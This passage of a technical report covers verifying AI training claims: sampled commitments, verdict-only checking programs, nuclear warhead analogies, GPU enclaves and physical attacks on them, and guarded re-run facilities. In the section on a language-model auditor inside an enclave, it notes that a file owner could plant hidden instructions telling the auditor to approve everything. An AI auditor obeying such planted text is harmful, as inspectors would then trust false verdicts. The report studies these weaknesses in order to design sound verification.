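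How much this matters depends on the claim. To understate the size of a run, a developer has to cheat on many steps. If it trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps used undeclared data, and an inspector who opened the data of seven random steps would have a 99% chance of finding some. If it used 10% more data than it declared, the inspector would need to open 49 steps for the same chance. These figures assume that the extra steps are in the record. If the developer left them out, the inspector has to rely on the tap's count.

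A single false step can still matter, because it could be where the record of a small run jumps to the weights of a larger, undeclared one. Checking the steps with the largest weight changes, as Jia and colleagues did, would expose a crude jump, so it seems sensible to do this as well as random sampling, but not instead of it. Some claims about the data can also be made false by a single batch. For example, a claim that the run used no patient records is false if one batch contains them.

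The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises a false item when examining one, and proof-of-learning failed on this point. An inspector can also mistake an honest step for a false one, because chips occasionally miscalculate without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or roughly 300 to 3,000 events over the 30.84 million chip-hours of the example run. If each spoiled a different step out of 100,000, a check of 300 steps would hit about one to nine of them in an honest run. The inspector therefore cannot treat every mismatch as fraud, and a careful cheat could try to make false steps look like hardware faults.

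### Storage and hashing for the example model

Commitments take up very little storage, but the developer also has to keep the material behind them until the inspector has chosen what to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose saving the weights from each of the most recent 100 steps, which takes 81 TB at 810 GB per snapshot. They estimate that this would cost less than 0.1% of a $100 million training budget. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes.

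The developer can save less often and re-run the steps in between, but each checkpoint then has to contain more than the weights. Adam, the usual rule for updating weights, keeps two running averages for each weight. At four bytes each, these add 3.2 TB, for a total of about 4 TB per checkpoint. A thousand checkpoints would take 4 PB, and re-running 300 sampled intervals would repeat 30% of the training. With 30,000 checkpoints, re-running 300 intervals would repeat only 1% of the training, but storage would grow to about 120 PB.

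Sampling during the run avoids most of this. In *SciCheck*, the developer commits to its checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data, the draw follows immediately, and the developer deletes the checkpoints that were not drawn. Large language models usually make only about one pass through most of their data, so an inspection of the example run would need shorter periods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a version in which the inspector supplies a new secret seed for each stretch of steps. The developer has to respond to the draw before it deletes the records of that stretch. If it cannot open a chosen item, it fails the check and gets no second draw, because otherwise it could claim to have lost any checkpoint that would expose it.

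The other difficulty is computing the hashes without slowing down training. The six tables per layer total about 35 GB across the model's 126 layers for every 2,048 tokens. Hashing a table from beginning to end would delay the chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that cuts each table into pieces, hashes the pieces in parallel on the AI chips, and hashes the list of results. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses shorter fingerprints. Its fingerprint for the weights lets an inspector later match a checkpoint to the record, and its data commitment allows checks of any fragment of the training data.

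Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5% to the cost of training, or $0.5 million to $1.5 million on a $100 million budget, assuming better software than they have now. They put the overhead of a simpler version at 1.6% to 3.3%, but say the estimate still needs testing on H100 chips under a realistic training load.

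## Agreeing on a checking program and limiting what it may output

The developer will not let the inspector's staff read the parts of the training record picked in the random draw. A checking program can examine them instead. It reads the weights, data and settings, and gives the inspector only a verdict.

The inspector has reason to fear that this program will output "pass" whatever the record contains, and the developer has reason to fear that it will leak secrets through its output, timing or error messages. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same two problems for decades. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) uses "certification" for the owner's tests that a device reveals nothing sensitive, and "authentication" for the inspector's tests that it works as specified and that nobody has altered it.

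### Secret inputs to public code

The two sides first write down what the program reads and what it may output. Suppose the claim is that the example model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The public inputs are that limit and the hashes that the developer published during the run. The secret inputs are the files behind the hashes. A simple program would then:

1. hash the secret files and compare the results with the published hashes
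2. count the operations, using a description of the model and the number of tokens
3. compare the total with the limit
4. output 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

The inspector can read every line of this code without learning the model's architecture, because the developer supplies the architecture separately, in a data file that lists each table of weights and its dimensions. The code contains only the general rule that a table with r rows and c columns adds about 6rc operations for every token that passes through it. This way, a developer with a sparse model could keep the number of active weights secret.

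The developer committed to the description before training and so cannot change it now, but it may have been false from the start. A fuller program therefore also re-runs a few sampled steps from the same description and tests whether they produce the recorded weights.

The inspector can supply private inputs too. In Harack's example of a test about biological weapons, the program would put the inspector's questions to the model without showing them to the developer.

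The program should accept only a fixed list of standard operations from the developer's file, because arbitrary code in the file could take control of the program and overwrite the verdict. This restriction can reveal something about the model, since a developer that has invented a new kind of layer must either ask for it to be added to the list or build it from smaller standard operations. Zero-knowledge proofs can also reveal some information about a model's design. Cankaya cites a proof system for image-recognition networks that commits to the architecture instead of publishing it, but still reveals the network's approximate scale.

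### Writing, reviewing and building the code

One side can write the program and the other review it, or they can write it together. Tolk wants all source code to be open to inspection and the design to be simple, modular and intended for authentication from the start. This is realistic for a program that only counts operations, but a program that re-runs training steps also needs the software that drives AI chips, which is far too large for anyone to read line by line.

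Alternatively, each side can write its own version of the checking program, and the verdict is released only if the versions agree. Cankaya recommends at least three separate sets of machines, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The inspector's version cannot add extra information to the output, because the output has to match the developer's version. It could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a mismatch, so the two sides have to agree on how many mismatches they will tolerate before they investigate.

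Reviewing the source code is not enough, because the computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Two compilations of the same source often differ, for instance because the compiler inserted the date or a folder name. To make the build reproducible, the two sides fix the compiler version and all its settings and remove such differences. Each side then compiles the program on its own computer, and they compare hashes of the resulting files. If the hashes match, each side knows that the compiled file came from the source it reviewed.

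A rigged compiler could still insert the same hidden code on both computers. Tolk recommends buying compilers anonymously, along with the hardware, so that an adversary does not know which copies to alter. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes another experiment on this problem, in which the two countries wrote the software for a plutonium detector twice to find out which version was easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a high-level language, and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to what the machine runs.

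The two sides then load the file. An enclave can prove which program it runs (see the next section). Without an enclave, they have to load the file together on a machine that both have examined.

### Catching a program that always passes

The inspector can test the program on records that should fail, such as one with an altered checkpoint and one whose total exceeds the limit. These records can come from a small made-up training run that contains no secrets, so both sides can see the results.

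Tolk warns that testing will not find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes a device work correctly during tests and give false results in use. Mixing the test records with the real one in random order makes such a switch harder to build. But the developer produces the real record and could plant a trigger in it that no test record contains, so the tests can only supplement the code review.

Choosing the machine at random helps against rigged hardware. Suppose the developer brings ten identical machines, and the inspector randomly picks one for the check and sends the other nine to a laboratory. If the laboratory can recognise tampering, it goes unnoticed only if the developer rigged exactly one machine and the inspector picked that one. The chance of that is at most 10%. The machine that ran the check cannot go to the laboratory because it has handled the developer's secrets. If the inspector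 supplies the machines, the developer can choose which one runs the check.

### Releasing the verdict and wiping the machine

To protect the developer, the output should have a fixed length, and a simple filter outside the main program should block anything that is not one of the agreed verdicts. Every error, including a crash, has to produce the same output, because a message such as "layer 127 not found" would reveal that the model has 126 layers. A digital signature can also carry hidden data if the signer chooses part of it at random, so it seems safer to leave the signing to a separate device that never sees the secrets.

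Timing can also reveal secrets. In Tolk's example, a radiation detector that finishes quickly suggests a strong source. Checking a training run would likewise take longer for a larger model. The two sides can agree to release the verdict at a fixed time, late enough for the slowest permitted check to finish. In Cankaya's design, the developer's equipment relays the verdict in batches or after a random delay. The inspector's machine gets a copy of the relayed signal, so it can detect any change to the verdict.

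Finally, the machine has to erase what it read. Cankaya describes filling all of its memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asking for the contents of random positions under a time limit. A machine that had kept the weights would not have room for all the random data. The process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI servers and hours for their drives. Doing the same before the check would reassure the inspector that no second program was already in memory.

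### Claims that need judgement

Some claims are hard to express as arithmetic, such as "this code trains the model in the way the developer described". *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting a language model in an enclave as the auditor, where it reads the secret files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". All parties can inspect the auditor's code, and the files' owner limits the number of questions because every answer reveals a little about the files.

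Rowstron tried a prototype on the public code of 21 computer science papers. When asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the results, the system gave the expected "yes" in 37 of 42 cases, and a human check supported the other five answers. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong papers, the system correctly answered "no" all 42 times. It was less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, where 18 of 63 answers changed between the two rounds even though the code was the same.

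The prototype did not test secrecy. It emulated its enclave, its auditor sent the files to an outside company's model, and it did not implement the constant response time that Rowstron suggests (20 minutes, for example). The owner of the files can also hide instructions in them that tell the auditor to approve everything. Rowstron sees no way to prevent this without weakening the audit, and relies on a signed record of every file the auditor read. This record may deter a company that could end up in court, but it is a weaker deterrent against a state.

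### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the US and Russia, the host country opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this as an example of states agreeing to let inspectors close to their secrets.

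Telling a real warhead from a fake is harder, because the radiation measurements that could distinguish them also reveal the warhead's design. The closest precedent for a checking program is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a result such as a green or red light.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish two kinds of check in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. An attribute check tests agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. It can work without classified reference objects, but the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. A template check compares the object's radiation fingerprint with that of a genuine warhead. It can detect missing material and distinguish types of warhead, but somebody first has to establish that the reference is genuine. In a training inspection,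 checking that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations is an attribute check, while checking that the weights are the ones inspected in March is a template check.

Norway and the UK began testing such methods together in 2007. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, inspectors from one invented country monitored the dismantling of another's warhead. A radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon, according to the UK government (2012). In a third exercise, in 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site. The hosts would not discuss how they had built the warhead container or hand over plans of the building, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals and the detector would work, or whether the host could fool the measurement. Someone inspecting an AI training run could have the same problem, even with a sound checking program, if the developer refused to explain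 the machine's wiring.

Norway and the United Kingdom also built an information barrier that reports only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample is above an agreed threshold. They tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then changed it to make it more accurate. In 2015 they still called it a research tool. They found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and guarding it afterwards, was "elaborate and time-consuming". They recommend designing the hardware and software jointly, starting from a detailed specification.

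### The zero-knowledge warhead protocol

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. Their protocol, which they published in full in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), is a template check. The host shines neutrons through a warhead onto detectors that form a bubble when a neutron hits them. The pattern of bubbles would normally show the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the pattern that a genuine warhead gives:

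preload + bubbles from the test = (N_max − N_ref) + N_test

Suppose the count with no object in the way (N_max) is 1,200, and the count behind the genuine warhead (N_ref) is 700 at one position. The host preloads the difference, 500 bubbles. A genuine warhead adds about 700, for a total of 1,200, the same as at every other position. The inspector sees a flat pattern that contains no information about the design. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 800, for a total of 1,300, well outside the random variation of about 35.

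A cheating host could preload the detectors with the complement of the fake's signal, but the inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use with the reference warhead and which with the test object. With one reference warhead and one test object, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3% chance of escaping it in all of five rounds.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. An identical pattern gave the expected flat result. The detectors clearly showed when the team had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was weaker when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because random variation alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. The team used bubble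 detectors to avoid electronics, which the host could tamper with and the inspector could use for snooping. In their version, the inspector also takes spare detectors home to test them.

A panel led by Sandia, the US weapons laboratory, examined the proposal in 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) regard the inspector's last-minute choice as a major strength because it gives confidence even when the inspector cannot watch the measurement. But a failed test reveals part of the preload, and so part of the secret. Even with a genuine warhead, slight misalignment could have the same effect. The protocol also shows only that the objects are the same, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. It therefore needs a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification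 system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests taking one at random from a missile base on an unannounced visit and keeping it under joint guard.

### Where the analogy fails

Some parts of an AI inspection are easier than a warhead inspection because software, unlike a warhead, can be copied. Both sides can keep a copy of the checking program, use a hash to confirm that the copies are identical, and study the program for as long as they like. Test records that should fail the check are easy to make and need not contain secrets. For warhead inspections, Marleau and colleagues also wanted a test object that should fail, but they could not yet say how to show the failure without exposing the preload. They expected each warhead measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, while a program can check thousands of small records in that time.

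Copying also creates problems that warhead inspectors do not have. A developer can show an inspector one copy of a model, or delete it, and keep others elsewhere, whereas a sealed warhead is in one place and is gone once the host dismantles it. Leaked weights also give a spy the model itself, while a spy with a picture of a warhead would still need plutonium and a factory to build one.

The nuclear record is also less encouraging for checking programs than for inspections in general. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three treaty types. Those systems relied mostly on declarations, counting, simple measurements, surveillance and remote sensors, rather than on a device that reads a secret and outputs a verdict. Baker's optimism about AI depends on someone first developing secure, privacy-preserving ways to inspect hardware. For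 warheads, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, decades of research have not yet produced a complete protocol. The British and Norwegian barrier only had to compare one ratio with a threshold. A program that re-runs training steps has to work on vastly more complex AI chips and software, so Cankaya would have each side rely on its own machines and compare the results.

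## Running the check inside chips that attest to their own software

Both sides have now reviewed the checking program and have a hash of the compiled file. The machine that runs this file usually belongs to the developer. An enclave should let the inspector confirm remotely that the machine is running the agreed file, and prevent anyone outside the enclave from reading the secrets the program works on.

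### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer burns a different secret key into every chip at the factory. The chip uses this key to certify a second key, which signs its reports.

When the machine starts, a small program that nobody can change loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, and the operating system loads the checking program. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register in the chip:

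new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next stage)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. A machine that loads a modified operating system therefore ends up with the wrong value, even if the checking program is genuine.

The processor also encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor. The operator's system software can normally read everything on a machine, but here it can read only encrypted data and track which addresses the enclave uses and when. Intel's older SGX protects a single program this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, so developers can use ordinary software.

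The inspector now sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number, the register's value and the firmware version. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old report. A chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer's root key, and the inspector compares the register's value with the value the agreed software should produce. The developer, which has kept its checkpoints and data encrypted, checks the same report and sends the decryption key to the enclave only if the report is correct.

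An attestation report can be correct and still mislead. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) suggests that incomplete measurement may be the most likely failure. If a setting that changes the program's behaviour is outside the measured files, the operator can change it without changing the hash. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service. The attestation report also describes the software only as it was at start-up, so an attacker who breaks into the operating system later can alter what runs without the report showing it.

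The report also does not cover anything outside the enclave. The same machine can run a second enclave with different software, and neither can observe the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Undeclared work using 1% of that capacity would reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in under four months. Attestation therefore does not replace the account of the whole data centre described earlier.

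### Extending the enclave to AI chips

An AI chip has its own memory and firmware, which the processor's report does not cover. According to NVIDIA, its chips measure their own start-up, open a secure session with the driver inside the processor's enclave, and sign a separate report. The enclave can check that report and attach it to its own.

Nvidia's recent chip generations differ in how many chips they can protect together. On Hopper, the generation that trained the example model, an enclave can include one AI chip or all eight in a server. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that the eight-chip mode treats the connections between the chips as private because a single customer has all eight. That protects one cloud customer from another, but it is a poor assumption when the developer under inspection owns the server. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those connections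 and can form protected groups of one, two, four or eight chips. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 AI chips and 36 processors in one rack, and Nvidia says the protection covers the full rack. The abstract for an Nvidia talk at CC Summit (2026) still calls it a challenge to attest dozens of chips and switches as one trusted system.

On the Blackwell server that Yin and Wang tested, the reports also left out the software that configures the switches between the chips and the routing tables that determine where the traffic goes. Both are on the host, outside the enclave, and the developer would control them during an inspection at its own site.

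The size of the protected group limits which checks can run on the example model. A server with eight B200 chips has about 1.5 TB of usable memory, which is enough for the model's 810 GB of weights, so one server could run tests on the finished model. Repeating a training step in the ordinary way also requires the optimiser's running averages, which bring the total to about 4 TB. A 72-chip rack would have room for this even if its chips had no more memory than a B200.

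### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one server with confidential computing on and off. Yin and Wang ran similar tests on a single B300, a later Blackwell chip. All four work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and neither paper tests whether the protection withstands an attack.

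| Work | Hardware | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | 8 × B200 | 13% more time per step |
| The same model, 8-bit | 8 × B200 | 24% more time per step |
| Training a sparse model of about 43 billion weights | 8 × B200 | 11% more time per step |
| Running a 229-billion-weight sparse model, tuned software | 4 or 8 × B200 | 1.5% or about 3% less output |
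| Running an 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 1 × B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Running a 27-billion-weight model, default settings | 1 × B300 | 13–26% less output |

The chips calculate at almost full speed in both modes. In Yin and Wang's test of matrix multiplication, the protected chip reached 99.8% of its normal rate. Delays arise when data or commands leave a chip, because the hardware has to encrypt them and transfers that normally overlap with other work have to wait. Software can remove much of the delay during inference. In one test on the B300, changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, which these results make believable for well-tuned inference but not for training.

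Training has a higher overhead because the chips exchange results in every step. If the 13% applied to the whole example run, it would add about 4 million chip-hours to Meta's 30.84 million. But the 13% comes from one server, and Meta's 16,384 chips would fill 2,048 servers. Asad and Grunseid report that the protection blocks the direct path that AI chips in different servers normally use to exchange data. The data must instead pass through the processors, over an encrypted link that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per chip. They did not measure training across servers, so the overhead for a run of the example's size is still unknown.

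Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a far larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Protected training on four chips took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average. Nvidia had not yet released the drivers for this kind of training, so the team emulated the encryption with their own code. For GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019, the slowdown was 41.6-fold, and sending fewer, larger messages cut it to about threefold. The B200 results supersede these numbers, but frequent small messages still slow protected training.

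### Systems that attest to training

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses enclaves to sign statements about data, training and test results. A "dataset enclave" reads the training data, computes a property such as the proportion of women in the records, and signs the result together with the data's hash. A "training enclave" trains the model and signs a statement containing the hashes of the data, the model's design and the finished weights. A third enclave can measure the model's accuracy on a test set. If the data hashes in the first two statements match, the inspector knows that the model was trained on data with the stated property, without seeing the data or the weights.

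Duddu and colleagues found that hashing the files and producing the attestation added at most 0.32% to the training time. That figure excludes any slowdown from the enclave itself, because the baseline run was already inside one. They used SGX on an ordinary processor, and their largest model had 14.7 million weights, about one 27,000th as many as the example model. One text model with only 2 million weights took 59 hours to train. The design could move to AI chips, and they planned a version for the H100.

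An enclave can compute the proportion of women in a file, but it can't determine whether the records are genuine or where they came from. Laminator relies on outside certifiers for those facts, so the inspector must also trust their signed certificates.

AICert, an open-source tool from the French company Mithril Security, applies a similar idea to cloud machines. A security chip measures the software at start-up, and AICert uses that measurement to tie a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. *Attestable Audits* (2025), from the University of Cambridge, covers the test stage. Its method runs an auditor's safety benchmark inside an enclave, which hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Its prototype ran typical benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model.

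*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system that moves training out of the enclave. It is for a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model. The provider trains on ordinary AI chips at close to normal speed. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, for example four layers of the model over eight training steps, and records the numbers that enter and leave each block. The provider sends hashes of these numbers to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave on an ordinary processor recalculates them. The enclave needs to hold only one block at a time, which avoids the memory problem that a model of the example's size would otherwise pose.

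Recording the blocks added 18% to 36% to the training time of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 14% to 32% to that of a 14-billion-weight model, with larger blocks adding less time. Recalculating one block of the 8-billion-weight model took 21 to 76 seconds. For comparison, training a much smaller image model entirely inside the processor's enclave took about 31 times as long as normal.

Storage would be a serious problem in pre-training. With the largest blocks tested, the 8-billion-weight model produced 131 GB of records for every 2,048 training texts. At that rate, the example run, which used about 1.9 billion texts of 8,192 tokens, would produce about 120 petabytes of records, and a model with 50 times as many weights would produce more. Drawing the blocks during the run, as described in the section on commitments, would let the developer delete most of the records as it went.

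AFTUNE also accepts small numerical differences between the recorded and recalculated results, because the processor rounds differently from the AI chips. Fang and colleagues forged proof-of-learning records by exploiting a similar tolerance. AFTUNE checks much smaller pieces and compares intermediate values, which probably makes forgery harder. But its customer supplies the data, and it trusts the base model as a starting point. The provider keeps the base model's weights secret but publishes a hash that fixes them. A developer under inspection chooses both the data and the starting weights, so it has more freedom to prepare a false record.

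### Whom each side has to trust

An enclave replaces trust in the developer's word with trust in several other parties:

| Party | What the inspector relies on | What the developer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It certifies only genuine chips and never signs a false report | The design has no hidden way to read the enclave |
| Firmware signer, usually the chip maker | No update makes the chip report the wrong software | No update exposes the enclave's memory |
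| Whoever has physical access | They have not extracted a signing key | They have not read the weights from the machine |
| Reviewers and builders of the code | The program cannot pass a false record | The program releases only the verdict |
| Host software that runs the switches | It connects only the declared chips | It does not divert traffic |
| Certifiers of data, if the claim needs them | Their certificates are true | They keep any data they see secret |

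The chip maker has the most power, because anyone who holds its certifying key can produce a valid report for any software without owning a chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese inspector of an American developer would have to trust that the US government could not get false certificates from any of them. An American inspector in China would worry more about what the developer had done to the chips than about false certificates. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty.

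A regulator in the vendor's country is in a much better position because it can investigate the vendor, and a developer caught with a tampered machine faces prosecution.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Enclaves have a long record of vulnerabilities. Researchers have extracted secrets from them with software alone, by exploiting how processors run instructions before confirming they are needed (Foreshadow) or by changing the processor's voltage (Plundervolt). Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update. In autumn 2025, three teams published attacks that require physical access. These are harder to fix because they exploit the way current servers encrypt their memory.

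The Battering RAM attack, by a team led by KU Leuven, required about $50 of equipment and access to the inside of a server with DDR4 memory. It let the attackers read and change an enclave's data on Intel's SGX. It also broke attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, so a machine with altered software could present the report expected from unaltered software. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an SGX machine's signing key with equipment costing less than $1,000.

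Both attacks applied to an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from a team that again included Georgia Tech and Purdue, worked on servers with DDR5, the current type, also for less than $1,000. It extracted signing keys from machines with Intel's newest protections and defeated AMD's as well. With a stolen Intel key, the team could also undermine Nvidia's attestation and present unprotected AI work as protected. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist such physical attacks.

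That reply is reasonable for cloud computing, where the customer owns the secrets, the cloud company owns the building, and the main danger is a dishonest employee. Locked cages and cameras help guard against that. In an inspection, the developer may own both the secrets and the building. It has months of undisturbed access, can practise on identical machines, and stands to gain far more than $1,000.

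Unlike an ordinary thief, the developer already has the weights and data, so it gains nothing by reading its own enclave. It wants to forge the verdict, and a stolen signing key is enough for that. Duddu and colleagues say that leaks of the model or data are not a concern in their setting, but that a leaked signing key would destroy the integrity of the attestations. The manufacturer can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but a developer that used the key only for inspections would have no reason to reveal the theft.

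If the machine were moved to the inspector's building, the inspector could use the same access to read the weights. So neither side should be alone with the machine, even if it has an enclave. Both sides would have to protect it with guards, seals and cameras, starting when it leaves the factory or a randomly chosen supplier, because a key extracted before the inspection is as useful as one extracted during it.

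### The case for purpose-built hardware

Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem with enclaves is that their hardware is hard to audit. Anyone can rebuild open-source software and compare hashes, but outsiders mostly can't see how a chip is designed, made and supplied. A factory visit may satisfy an inspector, but everyone else has to trust that inspector. Gloria Z thinks there are many software flaws and physical attacks, but that most can be fixed given years of deliberate attempts to break the chips.

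The attacks of 2025 suggest that auditing chips would not be enough. Intel and AMD had never promised protection against someone with access to the memory, so confirming that a chip matched its design would have left that weakness in place. Rival states need hardware that they can examine and that withstands attacks by its owner.

"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, aim at both. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. A second processor beside each AI chip would monitor the chip's data and check agreed rules, such as the operation count described earlier. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround the chip and processor and disable the device if someone tried to open it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats the processor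 and the enclosure as separate components so that different parties can design and make them.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would satisfy rival states. Manufacturers design them to resist attackers weaker than states and rush them to market, and buyers can rarely judge how secure they are. Open designs such as OpenTitan, which Google's Chromebooks use, would help, but a state might still suspect a subtle weakness that nobody can find in the finished design. Many people suspect, for example, that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American cryptographic standard.

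One solution is for both blocs to design the device jointly, with each side having to justify every choice. Another is for each bloc to supply its own monitoring processor, with the device locking if their outputs differ. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection that both blocs trust, perhaps from several nested enclosures made by different blocs. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal would still be viable even if this duplication raised the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

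The factories would need inspectors too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing and imaging one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a state slipped 1,000 rigged devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With ten rigged devices, the chance falls to 1%. Sampling is therefore a useful defence against a large undeclared training run, which would need many rigged devices. But stealing a model might take only one, so to prevent theft the developer has to rely on the enclosure and on random allocation of devices to customers.

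Estimates of how long this would take depend on what counts as finished. Aarne and Petrie think that states could expand a basic version fairly quickly and reach very high assurance given enough time. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years was for a simpler security processor, while the UN Scientific Advisory Board's range of two years to never was for hardware that would satisfy rival states. Gloria Z says that hardware is still far less open to inspection than software, but sees progress in open chip designs and in the commercial demand for private AI services. That demand funds better attestation and more open code, but it gives vendors much less reason to defend a chip against a government that owns the building that houses it.

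## Re-running samples of the training in a jointly guarded facility

If both sides have to guard the machine anyway, they don't need chips that protect their own secrets. They can put an ordinary cluster in a sealed room, bring in randomly chosen stretches of the training record, re-run them and release only whether the results match. Shavit's "trusted cluster" worked this way. The approach needs less new technology than enclaves or cryptographic proofs. However, repeating a computation on AI chips often gives slightly different numbers, and both sides have to know how to interpret the differences.

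### Who guards what

Baker and colleagues divide the guarding between the inspector and the developer. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the chips and other equipment, so that it can trust they have not been rigged. The developer controls the room around the cluster to prevent theft. Its guards check that nobody leaves with a storage device and that the operators' screens show only what they should. It also prevents stray cables and blocks radio signals, perhaps with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that stops radio waves). If the developer knows which tests the inspector will run, it can work out part of the output in advance and check for anything that does not belong. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the developer already takes that risk in its own data centres.

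In Cankaya's design, the three sets of machines described earlier, each trusted by a different party, form small clusters inside the developer's data centre. They have no outside connection and might take up only three racks. Cankaya follows a single customer request through the system, but a training step could take much the same route:

1. During the run, taps send the inspector hashes of the network traffic, and the developer keeps the traffic itself.
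2. The inspector later picks some of the hashes and sends its choice into the facility over a one-way link.
3. The developer supplies the data behind those hashes, along with the software versions, chip layout and other settings needed to repeat the work.
4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the computation.
5. Each cluster tests whether the work complied with the agreed rules.
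6. The clusters compare verdicts and release one only if they agree.

If the re-run gives a different result from the recorded one, the two sides investigate. The developer may have declared false settings or done different work, but a technical fault could also have caused the difference.

Both sides need to trust only the parts that control where data can go: the splitters that copy the light in a fibre, the one-way links and the enclosures. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. If a thorough examination would destroy a part, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory. Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that two rival states both trust. Nuclear researchers tried for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

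### Looking for backdoors in the chips

The inspector can repeat the developer's work most easily on the same kind of chip the developer used, but a company in the developer's country may have designed that chip. A chip with a hidden backdoor could detect an inspection and return whatever result the developer had recorded.

Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips. A laboratory would remove one layer at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the design that the maker disclosed. Modern chips have up to 100 layers. Stripping many copies to different depths and scanning them simultaneously would be faster but more expensive. The laboratory would still have to confirm that the disclosed design contains no backdoor.

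Cankaya is more doubtful, and cites researchers who made a backdoor by changing only the dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The change adds no circuitry and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite other work suggesting that closely examining selected parts might find some backdoors of this type.

It may be easier to keep the recorded result from the AI chips. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple processor that the inspector trusts sends the chips only the inputs to a computation, then compares the result they return with the recorded one. A rigged chip cannot copy the recorded result because it never receives it.

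The inspector could also avoid using the developer's type of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware, or emulating the developer's chip in software. One expert they interviewed estimated that emulation would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. At that rate, emulating a single step of a 100,000-step run would take a tenth as much computing as the whole run.

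### Why the same calculation gives different numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

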